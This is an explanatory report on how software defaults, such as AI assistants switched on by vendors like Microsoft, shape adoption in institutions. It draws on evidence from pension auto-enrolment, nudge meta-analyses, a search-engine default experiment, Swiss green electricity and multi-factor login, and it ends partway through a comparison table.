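# Default settings and the spread of AI in institutions

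## What is a default, and who sets it when an institution uses AI?

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody makes a choice. Printers, pension plans and employment contracts have them, and so does the software that offices, hospitals and courts use. Software companies now build AI assistants into those programs, often already switched on, so an institution can have AI before anyone there has decided to adopt it.

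At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for example, an update added Microsoft's chat assistant, Copilot Chat, to Word and Outlook. UW–Madison's *Microsoft Copilot Chat now available in M365 applications* told faculty, staff and students that the tool was "automatically enabled" and could tailor its answers to whatever document they had open. Washington State University's *Access Copilot Chat in Microsoft 365 Apps*, a notice of the same rollout in the summer of 2025, described it as a "permanent, Microsoft-driven change", and the university could not give its staff an exact date. About nine months later, on April 15, 2026, Microsoft removed the assistant from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for university accounts without a paid subscription. The University of Arizona's *Microsoft Copilot Update* told staff that the removal was also "not a university-specific decision".

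### Defaults, choices, mandates and bans

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein (2015), in *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy?*, describes a default as "what happens if they do nothing", where "they" are the people with a choice to make. Voter registration, an example from Sunstein's *Autonomy by Default*, illustrates the main arrangements. In most American states residents must sign up before they can vote, which is opt-in. Oregon and California register the eligible residents they know of and let them decline, which is opt-out. A state could also refuse to issue a driver's licence until the applicant has said yes or no to registering. That would be an active choice, in which there is no default and the person must choose before going on. Or the state could keep either default and put the question prominently on the licence form. Sunstein calls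 this prompted choice, and a person who skips the question still gets the default.

The same arrangements carry over to an AI assistant in an office, with mandates and bans added.

| Arrangement | If the worker does nothing | What the worker may do |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The assistant stays off | Turn it on |
| Opt-out | The assistant is on | Turn it off |
| Prompted choice | The default behind the question applies | Answer the question or skip it |
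| Active choice | The worker cannot go on | Pick on or off |
| Mandate | The worker is breaking a rule | Use the assistant |
| Ban | The assistant stays off | Work without it |

A default differs from a mandate or a ban because people can choose otherwise, but the distinction is not always clear in practice. In December 2025 the US Defense Department put GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, on the desktops of nearly its whole workforce, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every member should log in and build it into their work immediately. Although this was worded as a mandate, a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force, interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), did not feel forced to use the tool and had decided to leave it alone until somebody explained which tasks it was for. For that person the order worked much like an opt-in. In February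 2026 the European Parliament instead disabled writing tools and virtual assistants on lawmakers' work devices as a precaution, although nobody had reported any harm, according to OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026).

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) defines active choice in retirement saving as "no default and compulsory choice". Sunstein argues that somebody still has to decide what happens to a person who refuses to answer. The institution can punish the refusal, as Australia does with people who do not vote. It can withhold something related, such as the use of a computer until its owner has picked the privacy settings. Or it can leave the person without the product, as shops do. Sunstein also points out that some people would rather not choose, because they are busy or know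 too little, and that forcing them to is itself paternalistic. A compromise is to ask people whether they want to decide for themselves or take the standard setting.

### One setting, followed down the chain

Microsoft has tried more than one of these arrangements for a single setting, which controls whether Copilot Chat is pinned to the navigation bar in Outlook, Teams and the Copilot app. The setting matters far less than a medical decision, but it shows who can change what.

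The software vendor sets the first default. Until spring 2025, if an organisation took no action, Microsoft's software asked each worker whether to pin the Copilot Chat assistant, an approach called prompted choice. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2025) announced that from May 1 it would pin Copilot Chat for workers without a paid Copilot licence, who could then unpin it. The company cited feedback that the question interrupted people and led them to skip pinning, after which they did not know how to find the tool. The change applied to every tenant (one organisation's separate account on the shared service) still set to "ask users", including any whose administrators had chosen that option on purpose as well as those whose administrators had never made an explicit choice.

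The administrator, who controls the organisation's software settings for everyone else, makes the next choice. Microsoft now offers administrators two options, "pin", which it recommends, and "do not pin". Choosing "do not pin" makes the assistant opt-in rather than banning it, because workers can still add it themselves from their app store.

A team manager has less control. Microsoft allows a separate pinning policy for a group of users, but it advises most customers against this because it is complex to manage, and the policy is set in an administrators' console. A manager who wants the assistant out of sight for a team handling disciplinary files, for example, would normally have to ask the administrator. The manager does control the instructions the team works under. Individual workers can unpin the assistant, and it stays unpinned in later sessions.

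Other products let administrators prevent users from changing a setting. Zoom's *Administrative Controls* describes a hierarchy for AI features in video meetings in which administrators can turn a feature on or off for the whole account or for a group, and can lock some settings. Institutions use this power differently. Stanford keeps Zoom's AI features off until a user turns them on. The New School, a university in New York, has meeting summaries on by default, and in its *Managing Zoom AI Companion Settings* a control over who gets access to the AI appears as locked. An institution's administrators can therefore change a vendor's default before it reaches workers, provided they review it.

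That proviso matters because the people at the top of the chain may choose badly for those further down. Sunstein's law review article *Deciding by Default* gives three possible reasons: whoever picks a default may be poorly informed, self-interested, or applying one rule to people in different situations. A vendor that sets one default for a hospital, a primary school and a tax office could choose badly for all three reasons.

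The member of the public whose case an institution is handling often has the most at stake in the decision, but usually has no setting to change. An ordinary participant in a Zoom meeting can at least send the host a request to turn off the AI summary, whereas a patient or benefits claimant may never see the screen. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who work in, or closely with, American medicine, law, journalism and public services. One interviewee, a legal expert, recalled that probation officers used to explain why they thought someone was likely to reoffend, and a defence lawyer could question an expert who testified to it. Now, the interviewee said, the lawyer gets a score and cannot cross-examine it. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (2026), the ethicist Odia Kane doubts that settings would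 help people in this position even if they had them. A person who turns off location tracking in one app, for instance, still has to leave it on for another. Kane's essay is an argument about consent and personal data and includes no measurements.

### Five places where an AI default can sit

An institution can have defaults at several points in the same piece of work, so describing an AI feature as "on" leaves much unspecified.

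One default is whether the feature is available at all. This default changed at Wisconsin when the Copilot icon appeared, and again when the icon disappeared.

Another default is whether a feature starts automatically. Zoom's meeting summary can start when the host presses a button, or it can start by itself. The University of Southern California warns its staff that if one box is ticked, the summary begins as soon as anyone starts the meeting, whether or not the host is there. The New School tells hosts to leave that box unticked, so its summaries are available by default but start only on request. Less visible processes can also start automatically. A defence official told DefenseScoop that Google's model on GenAI.mil appeared to draw on stored web pages unless the user switched this off, and that average users would not know to look for such a setting.

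A default can also be built into how each decision is made. Suppose a benefits office's case files open with the AI's recommendation already filled in. The caseworker can overwrite it, but doing nothing accepts it. Suppose a second office has the same software, staff and cases, and differs only in the starting point of the decision, because its caseworkers must write down a view before the recommendation appears.

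AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps, have an approval setting that controls which actions they may take without asking a person first. An agent that answers correspondence might draft a letter and wait for approval, or it might send the letter itself. If nobody changes the setting, the default determines which of these happens.

The law is the last place where defaults are set. Sunstein describes contract law as consisting largely of default rules, which fill in whatever the parties left unsaid. In the United States, for example, an employer can dismiss an employee for any reason unless the contract provides otherwise. Lawmakers can write the same kind of rule for AI. A statute might guarantee a human decision unless the person agrees to a machine's, or it might let the machine's decision stand unless the person asks for a human. A legislature or court, outside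 the software chain, then sets the default, and members of the public may gain some ability to change it in their own cases.

### Availability, use, reliance and dependence

Putting AI in front of people by default does not by itself change how an institution works. Getting from one to the other involves four stages, and evidence about one stage is weak evidence about the next.

A feature is available if a person could use it, whether or not they do. In a registrar's office where the Copilot icon appears in Word and nobody clicks it, Copilot is available but unused. Much of UW–Madison seems to have been in that position. All of its students and employees had access to Copilot in the four programs, but when Microsoft withdrew it, the university's *Microsoft removed Copilot AI from Word, Excel, PowerPoint & OneNote* put the number of people affected at fewer than 1,000.

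Use means that people actually operate the feature, and researchers can measure it by users, tasks or frequency. An office can use AI regularly without letting it decide anything. One of Yu and colleagues' interviewees, speaking of public services, called AI recommendations "just another piece of information for decision-makers to consider", and thought personal stories and past experience usually swayed people more.

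Reliance begins when the AI's output determines the result, in whole or in part. If a law firm's lawyers read only the documents that a search tool marks as relevant, the tool shapes the case, including through what it misses. A lawyer in the same interviews warned that a person reading everything would sometimes notice a document the algorithm had passed over. Reliance can be sensible. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that the person would have done better to reject. As long as the firm's lawyers could still review all the documents themselves, the firm relies on the tool without depending on it.

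Dependence means that an institution could no longer do the work adequately without the AI. The same firm would become dependent if, after some years, it had stopped training junior lawyers to review documents and had nobody left who could take over when the tool failed. A little over a week after the launch, some of the military personnel who spoke to DefenseScoop feared a similar future, in which troops would not learn to write and handle routine paperwork on their own.

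Dependence also links defaults to gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. Defaults might contribute to this because a setting left on in thousands of offices could move work from people to AI without anyone in those offices deciding to move it.

### Two separate decisions to adopt

Whether an available AI tool gets used in an office depends on two choices, usually made by different people. Yu and colleagues define adoption by an organisation as the choice to procure and deploy a tool, and adoption by a decision-maker as voluntarily and consistently consulting it at work. Reliance comes after both, and they define it more narrowly as the rate at which people replace their own initial judgement with the AI's.

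An institution and the people who work in it can make different choices about AI because their reasons differ. Yu and colleagues reviewed ten earlier papers on organisational adoption, of which all ten mentioned problems with data and four mentioned the wish to save money or time. When their interviewees discussed individuals' choices, they emphasised professional experience, distrust of the model, harm to patients or clients, and above all who gets the blame. One medical interviewee, concerned about the cost of malpractice insurance, did not want to be told what to do by an algorithm unless using it also removed the liability. The journalists, lawyers and public servants Yu and colleagues heard about used tools to search and sort large collections of documents, but doctors seldom did, even though reviewing patient histories is a large part of their work. The study interviewed sixteen people,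 some of them recruited through other contacts, so it can show that these reasons exist but not how common they are.

Individual adoption can also come first. Some defence personnel were using commercial chatbots for their paperwork before GenAI.mil existed. The Wisconsin case doesn't fit either definition well, because the assistant arrived inside Microsoft office software the university already had. A vendor's default can produce what looks like organisational adoption without the organisation having chosen it, while workers can still decide whether to use the tool. The Pentagon did choose to adopt its platform, and promoted it with a memorandum and posters, but workers there could also decide whether to use it. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reports that this growth happened over the platform's first six months, in a department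 where 3.5 million people had access.

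## How strong are default effects, and why do people leave a default alone?

The effect of turning on an AI assistant by default depends partly on how many people leave it on and why. Most research on these questions concerns pensions, shopping, health care and web search. The findings show how defaults can work but do not predict what share of workers would keep an AI assistant on.

### Automatic enrolment in American pension plans

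The best-known evidence comes from the 401(k), a retirement savings plan that many American employers run for their staff. Employees pay in a share of their salary, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Traditionally, employees had to sign up to join. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs new employees up at a set contribution rate, and they can change the rate or leave.

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea compared employees hired before and after a large US company introduced automatic enrolment in its retirement savings plan. Participation between the third and fifteenth months of employment rose from 37% to 86%, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a 2024 review by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, including Madrian. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, give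 the lower figure as 50%, which would still leave a gap of 36 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had neither left the plan nor changed their contribution or investments.

Employees also tended to keep the contribution rate their employer had picked. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that first enrolled people at 3% of salary and later at 6%. Among employees with 15 to 24 months of service, 28% of those who started under the 3% default were contributing 3%, and 24% were contributing 6%. Under the 6% default, 4% were contributing 3%, and 49% were contributing 6%. The choice of default seems to have changed how much about a quarter of these employees contributed. Matching contributions had less influence on whether people took part. When another employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching, participation fell by only 8 percentage points.

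Many employees seem to have wanted to save already, so the default may not have overridden their wishes. In a 2001 survey at a large employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did so. Carroll and colleagues analysed another company that had required new employees to state a contribution rate by a deadline, a policy called active choice, before it moved to opt-in. In the third month of employment, participation was 28 percentage points higher under active choice than under opt-in, and opt-in employees took two and a half years to reach the same level. Many people who had not signed up were apparently putting off the decision, and they agreed to save once they had to choose.

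So the gap between the two arrangements also narrows over time. At other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points in the sixth month of employment, but by only 31 to 34 points in the thirty-sixth.

### The average effect, and how widely results vary

The main summary of default effects outside pensions is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-out default with an opt-in one. They found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

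Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If donations to a charity formed bell curves of equal width in both groups, a d of 0.68 would mean that the average person in the opt-out group donated more than about 75% of the people in the opt-in group did. In the 38 of 58 sets that involved yes-or-no choices, the opt-out default raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

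An average like this is a poor guide to any single case. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were significantly negative. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, and the rest was sampling error. White and colleagues report one reversal, in which 75% of parents chose to have their sons vaccinated against human papillomavirus when they had to opt in, and 52% when they had to opt out.

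Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. They also had a graduate student and a research assistant rate how far each study's design drew on three psychological mechanisms: endorsement (people take the default as advice), endowment (people feel that they already have the default option) and ease (staying takes less effort than changing). Studies with higher ratings for endorsement or endowment had larger effects, though the endowment result weakened in a stricter check. Ease made no detectable difference, but the experiments hardly varied effort, so this does not show that effort is unimportant. Real institutions do vary it. Chile, for example, at one point stopped letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and required a notarised statement instead.

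Time pressure may matter too. In some of White and colleagues' four experiments on small charitable donations, certain participants had only two seconds to decide. The default had a clear effect when people decided quickly, but little or no effect when they took longer. However, the stakes were tiny (ten cents in the first experiment), and pensions don't fit the pattern well, since employees have months to reconsider a contribution and Madrian and Shea still found a very large effect.

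### The dispute over publication bias

All these averages depend on which studies were published. If journals and researchers favour striking results, the published literature will exaggerate the typical effect, a problem known as publication bias. The debate about this bias has been fiercest over nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. Nudges include defaults, reminders and clearer labels.

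*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43, acknowledging "moderate publication bias". *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) replied that the bias was severe. It re-analysed the same data by combining several models of how results might go unpublished, giving more weight to the models that fit best, and the average fell to d = 0.04.

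Maier and colleagues' result for defaults is less drastic than their title. Both teams group defaults with other changes to how options are arranged, in a category they call "structure". The average effect for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with plausible values from 0 to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23, and the data favoured a real average effect by about three to one. They judged the evidence for this category inconclusive, whereas the evidence for nudges that supply information or assistance pointed towards no average effect.

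In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. One of that meta-analysis's tests for missing studies suggested that eight studies with unusually large effects were absent, and adding them would have raised the average to 0.80. Such tests can mislead when results vary as much as these do, and Jachimowicz and colleagues advised caution. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a separate estimate of 0.58 for defaults, but it is based on 14 observations and has an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

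The dispute has since turned to the corrections. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the effects in the Mertens data are positive. The models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, and those failures must have gone unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few worked well and hardly any backfired, so they can't show which account is right. Using a method that avoids the bell-curve assumption, Replication Index puts the average at 0.37 (with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60). That average covers only positive results, so it can't be used as the expected effect of an untried nudge. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, treats the Mertens paper as typical of what goes wrong in meta-analysis.

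The published averages for default effects are probably too high, though nobody has shown by how much. The pension findings are more reliable because they come from the records of whole groups of employees, and participation jumped by similar amounts at several companies. But the early pension results were a misleading guide to how much people would eventually save.

### How a large first effect became a small one

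Joining a pension plan is only one step towards having money in retirement. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to people's savings after they joined. Several of these economists had helped establish the early findings. They studied nine US firms that introduced automatic savings policies between 2005 and 2011, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. This is a natural experiment, because the employers, not the researchers, created the two groups.

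Four of the firms studied introduced automatic enrolment alone. Two already had it and added automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution by 1% of salary each year unless the employee objects. Three introduced both together. For each employee, the researchers calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the savings the person finally kept. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised that rate by 0.6% of income and automatic escalation raised it by 0.2%.

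Beshears and colleagues show that, for the four firms with automatic enrolment alone, the estimate shrinks as the calculation includes more of what happened.

| What the calculation includes | Estimated rise in saving, in percentage points of salary |
|---|---|
| First year of employment, projected forward | 2.2 |
| Five years of employment | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions lost by people who left early | 1.5 |
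| Withdrawals as well | 0.6 |

The drop from 2.2 to 1.8 comes from the comparison group, where employees had to sign up themselves. They gradually did so, and they raised their contributions faster than the automatically enrolled employees did. Some of the saving that the default produced would therefore have happened later anyway. At the firm with the highest starting rate, 5%, automatic enrolment also seems to have lowered the contributions of some employees who would otherwise have chosen to contribute more.

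The next drop, to 1.5, reflects job changes. In many plans, employees can keep the employer's contributions only after a certain length of service, up to five years at some of the nine firms. Between 43% and 90% of new employees, depending on the firm and group, left within five years, and many forfeited some of the employer's contributions.

Withdrawals account for the largest drop, from 1.5 to 0.6. Across the nine firms, people leaving a job took out an average of 42% of their balances in cash. Automatic enrolment had created many small accounts, and people with small accounts were especially likely to empty them. Employers could also close an account holding less than $1,000 and send the employee a cheque.

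Another reason the effect of automatic escalation shrank is that many people refused it. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%. At the five firms in the study that used escalation, only 40% of the employees still working there followed the default on the first date their contributions were due to rise. In a larger group of 21 plans, acceptance was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their contributions at a similar pace without the policy, since employees hired before the policy had done so.

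Choi and colleagues warn that nine firms are a small sample, and acceptance rates differ elsewhere. The investment company Vanguard has reported that about 60% of employees in its plans accept escalation. Substituting Vanguard's rates raised the estimated effect at the firms with escalation by only 0.4% of income.

Even in these results, most employees followed the default in the first months. But the default did not cover later decisions, such as whether to cash out on leaving, and people who never had the default were moving in the same direction on their own. For similar reasons, an AI feature that many people leave on could change their work less than the number of active accounts suggests.

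### Reasons for leaving a default alone

Some people keep a default because they like it. In an online experiment on organ donation by Johnson and Goldstein, which White and colleagues summarise, 82% of participants agreed to be donors when donation was the default, 79% when they had to choose with no default, and 42% when the default was not to donate. Most people who kept the donation default would therefore have chosen to donate anyway, but many who kept the opposite default would also have agreed to donate if they had been asked to choose.

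People may stay with an option they would not have chosen for several reasons. One is the switching cost, which is the time, effort or money that a change takes. This cost is high if switching requires a notarized form and low if there is a visible off button. Procrastination can make even a small cost matter more, because the effort comes today and the benefit comes later. Beshears and colleagues report that when employers let staff join a pension plan by ticking one box for a preset contribution and investment, participation among people who had not joined rose by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months.

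People also leave defaults alone through inattention. They may not know that a setting exists, or may intend to change it and forget. Because they never consider whether the change is worth the effort, making it easier does little, but a reminder or a question they must answer may help a lot.

Implied endorsement affects people who do notice the default. They assume that whoever chose it knew what was good for them, so the effect depends on trust. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever set them.

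Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. A person who already has the default option may see switching as a loss, and the advantages of the alternative may not seem large enough to make up for it. Even the label can have this effect, as in another study where people found a policy more attractive when researchers arbitrarily called it the status quo.

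The last cause is lack of experience with the alternative. People know the default from using it, but they often have to guess how good the alternative is. If they underestimate it, they will keep the default even when they are paying attention and could switch for free.

### A simple model, worked for 1,000 people

These causes fit into a short formula, which simplifies the one in Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*:

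P(leave) = a × P(gain > k)

Here a is the share of people who pay attention to the choice. The gain is how much better the alternative seems to a person than the default, and k is the burden of switching, in the same units. A person leaves the default only if they pay attention and the perceived gain exceeds k. Endorsement, loss aversion and lack of experience all lower the perceived gain. The formula also assumes that people with a lot to gain are no more attentive than anyone else.

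In an invented example, 1,000 office workers receive software with an AI assistant switched on. Half of them think about the setting at some point, so a is 0.5. If asked, 300 would say they would rather work without the assistant, and for 200 of those the gain is worth the trouble of finding the setting. The probability of leaving the default is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, so 100 workers turn the assistant off and 900 keep it.

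The assistant suits 700 of the 900 workers who kept it on. Another 100 would slightly prefer to be without it but don't think turning it off is worth the effort, and the remaining 100 would turn it off if they thought about it. A usage report showing that 90% of workers have kept the assistant on doesn't distinguish between these groups.

The model also shows which changes would reach whom.

| Change | a | P(gain > k) | Workers who leave the default |
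|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Switching becomes effortless | 0.5 | 0.30 | 150 |
| Everyone gets a reminder and reads it | 1.0 | 0.20 | 200 |
| Everyone must choose, with no effort | 1.0 | 0.30 | 300 |
| Everyone must choose after two weeks without the assistant | 1.0 | 0.45 | 450 |

Effortless switching adds 50 leavers and a reminder adds 100, but the two together add 200, because some people face both obstacles and stay unless both are removed. The last row assumes that 150 more workers discover they prefer working without the assistant. A trial could equally well reduce the number who leave, if people found that they missed it.

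### An experiment that separates the causes

It is impossible to tell which term in the formula is responsible just by observing that people keep a default. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment on web search to find out. Google is the default search engine in Chrome, and Microsoft's Bing is the default in Edge. In spring 2024 the team recruited American desktop users from an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them mainly used Google at the start.

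The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | Bing's share stayed at about 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and guided them through setting it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | 81% accepted; among those who moved, Bing's share was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months |
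| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | Bing's share during the two weeks was 31%, 64% or 74%, depending on the payment; of those who switched for $10, 33% then chose to keep Bing |

Everyone in the active-choice group had to consider which search engine to use and could switch with almost no effort. Hardly any Google users switched, which suggests that inattention and effort had not been keeping many of them on Google. The researchers therefore estimated the switching cost at less than one cent per two weeks. When asked, most Google users believed they preferred Google.

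Inattention helped keep people in the default-change group on Bing. They had agreed to use it for two days, but many never switched back. In a later survey of those still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to stay. The switch-bonus group had also used Bing, but the researchers prompted its members to make a fresh choice. By the end, Bing's share was about 40% across the whole default-change group and 22% across the whole switch-bonus group. Mainly from that gap, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%) are persistently inattentive and keep whatever default they have, and that the others have an 82% chance of considering the choice in any two-week period.

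The results suggest that people sometimes ignore a setting even when more than a little is at stake for them. If they ignored only settings that mattered little to them, people with a strong preference for Google would have noticed that they were on Bing and switched back, and the default-change group would have ended up close to the switch-bonus group.

With these estimates, the formula predicts what would happen if Bing became the default for 1,000 Chrome users who had all tried both search engines. About 820 would prefer Google. Only 66% of people ever consider the choice, so 0.66 × 820, or about 541, would go back to Google. The other 279 would stay on Bing although they preferred Google. When Google is the default, the same inattention has almost no visible effect, because it mostly affects people who would have chosen Google anyway.

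The team also tested how much people respond to quality. For some of the users they had paid to try Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, so that the most relevant links came last. Those users rated Bing lower. Their use of it fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the data are also consistent with no fall or with a drop of up to 9 points.

### A default also decides what people get to know

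A third of the people who had moved to Bing for $10 kept it when the researchers asked them to choose. Inattention cannot explain this, because they were paying attention by then and had help with switching. In the final week of the experiment, Bing's share was 22% across the whole switch-bonus group, including people who had turned the money down, but only 2.5% in the active-choice group. Both groups had chosen freely, and the difference was that many people in the switch-bonus group had used Bing for two weeks.

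In a survey by Allcott and colleagues that allowed multiple answers, 66% of people who had kept Bing in this way said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. These answers suggest that people both learned about the product and formed a habit, but the experiment does not fully separate the two processes. Two weeks of use raised Bing's estimated value to Chrome users by only 21 cents per two-week period, but this was enough to change many decisions because many users were nearly indifferent between the search engines.

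Trying the alternative made no such difference to Bing users. When the researchers required them to make an active choice, 14% moved to Google, and a paid trial of Google did not noticeably raise that share. The groups were small, with 32 and 33 people, but the contrast makes sense because a trial should matter most when the alternative is unfamiliar, and presumably most Bing users already knew what Google was like.

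Google's default position therefore protects it by keeping most people from ever using Bing. When they are offered a free choice, they compare a product they know with one they have to imagine. A default can shape later choices in this way even when everyone is paying attention and switching takes no effort. Similarly, clerks who have only ever worked with an AI assistant switched on would have little basis for judging what their work would be like without it, however fairly their employer asked.

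Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate policies for the US desktop search market, where they estimated Google's share at 88.9%. Adding a choice screen when people first install Chrome, like the one European regulators required for Android phones, would lower that share only to 87.6%. Making Bing the default everywhere would lower it to 50.1%, but would leave users worse off by the equivalent of about $73 each per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.

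A delayed choice screen combines the two policies. Bing would be the default for the first two weeks, after which the browser would require each person to choose. The researchers estimate that Google's share would fall to 74.1% and that users would be about as well off as before. People would get to know Bing, and those who disliked it but would never have changed the setting themselves would switch when required to choose. Nobody has tried this policy, and the estimate depends on people learning what they need to know about Bing within two weeks. When the researchers allowed for slower learning, the policies that expose people to Bing had larger effects.

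The participants were people who take online surveys for money, so they may have been unusually willing to change search engines for $10. Microsoft supplied some of the data for the wider study, three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a consultant for Google. The researchers also think few participants signed up on computers managed by an employer, and that their results may therefore understate how hard it is to leave a default set by an institution.

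## Do organisations follow defaults as individuals do?

There is good reason to expect organisations to be less passive about defaults than pension savers or people searching the web. A company has a budget, procurement rules and often a security team. It also pays administrators to manage its software, and checking settings is part of their job, whereas an employee may never look at a pension form. If this reasoning is right, a vendor's default should sway households but have little effect on firms.

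### Green electricity in Swiss firms

Two Swiss electricity suppliers made renewable electricity the default for both households and enterprises. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, studied more than 200,000 households and 8,000 enterprises served by these suppliers. Around 80% of customers in both groups kept the default, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years.

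*Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*, an earlier presentation by Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2017), describes one of the suppliers in more detail. Until 2015, customers who did nothing received a mix of nuclear power, fossil power and power of unknown origin. From 2016 they received Swiss hydropower unless they asked for the old mix. The share of businesses on this renewable product rose from 0.53% to 82.72%, and the share of households from 1.95% to 85.83%. Businesses resisted slightly more than households, with 16% of the 7,889 businesses on the conventional product after the change, compared with 11% of households.

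Businesses had little to gain by switching away from the green default. In 2016 the conventional product cost them an average of one centime less per kilowatt-hour, so a small shop using 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year would have saved about 80 francs, and a firm using 100,000 about 1,000. Firms also had little reason to notice the change on their bills, because the supplier had lowered its business prices at the same time. A firm that did nothing paid the same average rate for hydropower as it had paid for the conventional mix the year before.

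Renewable power became the default for businesses in the same year that its extra cost to them fell from three centimes to one, so the effect of the default is harder to separate from the effect of price. The extra cost of a greener premium product, which was never the default, also fell, from seven centimes to four. Its share among businesses rose only from 0.30% to 0.91%, which suggests that lower prices alone persuaded few firms to switch.

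If firms with larger bills had examined their contracts more carefully, the default should have had less effect on them. Liebe and colleagues divided the businesses into four groups by consumption, and the effect was between 81 and 83 percentage points in every group. This is evidence against the objection, at least for decisions of this kind. However, a green contract doesn't change how a firm works. It requires no staff training or sharing of confidential documents, and some managers were probably glad to have it. The study can't show how firms would treat a default that changes their employees' daily work.

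### Multi-factor login before and after Microsoft switched it on

Login security is a closer comparison, because it affects workers directly and can annoy them. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. Microsoft made it mandatory for consumer accounts in 2013, but organisations controlled their own login policies. For them, Microsoft tried persuasion, then a lower price, and finally a default, and it published the results in 2023.

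| Stage | What Microsoft did | Share of organisations' users with multi-factor login |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ran promotional campaigns | 0.7% |
| A year after the 2018 price change | Made it free on every plan | 1.8% |
| After the 2019 default | Switched it on for new tenants | More than 25% |
| 2023 | Extended the default to existing tenants, starting in 2022 | Just over 37% |

More than 80% of new tenants left Microsoft's "security defaults" setting on, as did more than 94% of the existing tenants that received it. By 2023 it accounted for over half of all multi-factor login on the service.

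These are Microsoft's internal figures, with no control group, and the pandemic changed how people worked over the same period. The starting point is also uncertain. Weinert (2020) wrote in Microsoft's *Introducing security defaults* that about 9% of organisations' users ever encountered multi-factor login, on "the most optimistic measurement". A rise from 9% to 37% would still be large, but some of it might have happened without the default. Among organisations that buy their login system from Okta, a competitor, use of multi-factor login has risen fairly steadily since 2020 and reached 70% of users in January 2025, according to Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025). Those customers had bought a dedicated login product, so they probably cared more about security than most.

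The 94% acceptance rate is weak evidence about organisations that manage their settings actively, because Microsoft selected organisations that had left theirs alone. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) explains that Microsoft was aiming the rollout at tenants that had not changed any security settings since they were set up, starting with those whose software was least likely to break. Administrators received notices by email and then a prompt when they signed in, and they could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it.

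Some organisations turned the default off to get more control over security. Only a few hundred of the first 60,000 or so new tenants with security defaults opted out, and Weinert reported that most of them did so to use Conditional Access, a Microsoft tool that lets administrators write their own login rules.

### A price of zero and a setting that is already on

Bundling means selling a feature as part of a product the customer already buys, which removes the separate price and often the separate purchasing decision. With a default, the feature is already switched on, so the customer doesn't have to act. Bundling and defaults often occur together, but the Swiss and Microsoft cases make it possible to distinguish them.

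| | Off until someone acts | On until someone acts |
|---|---|---|
| Costs extra | Multi-factor login in 2017: 0.7% of users | Swiss green electricity: about 80% of businesses stayed |
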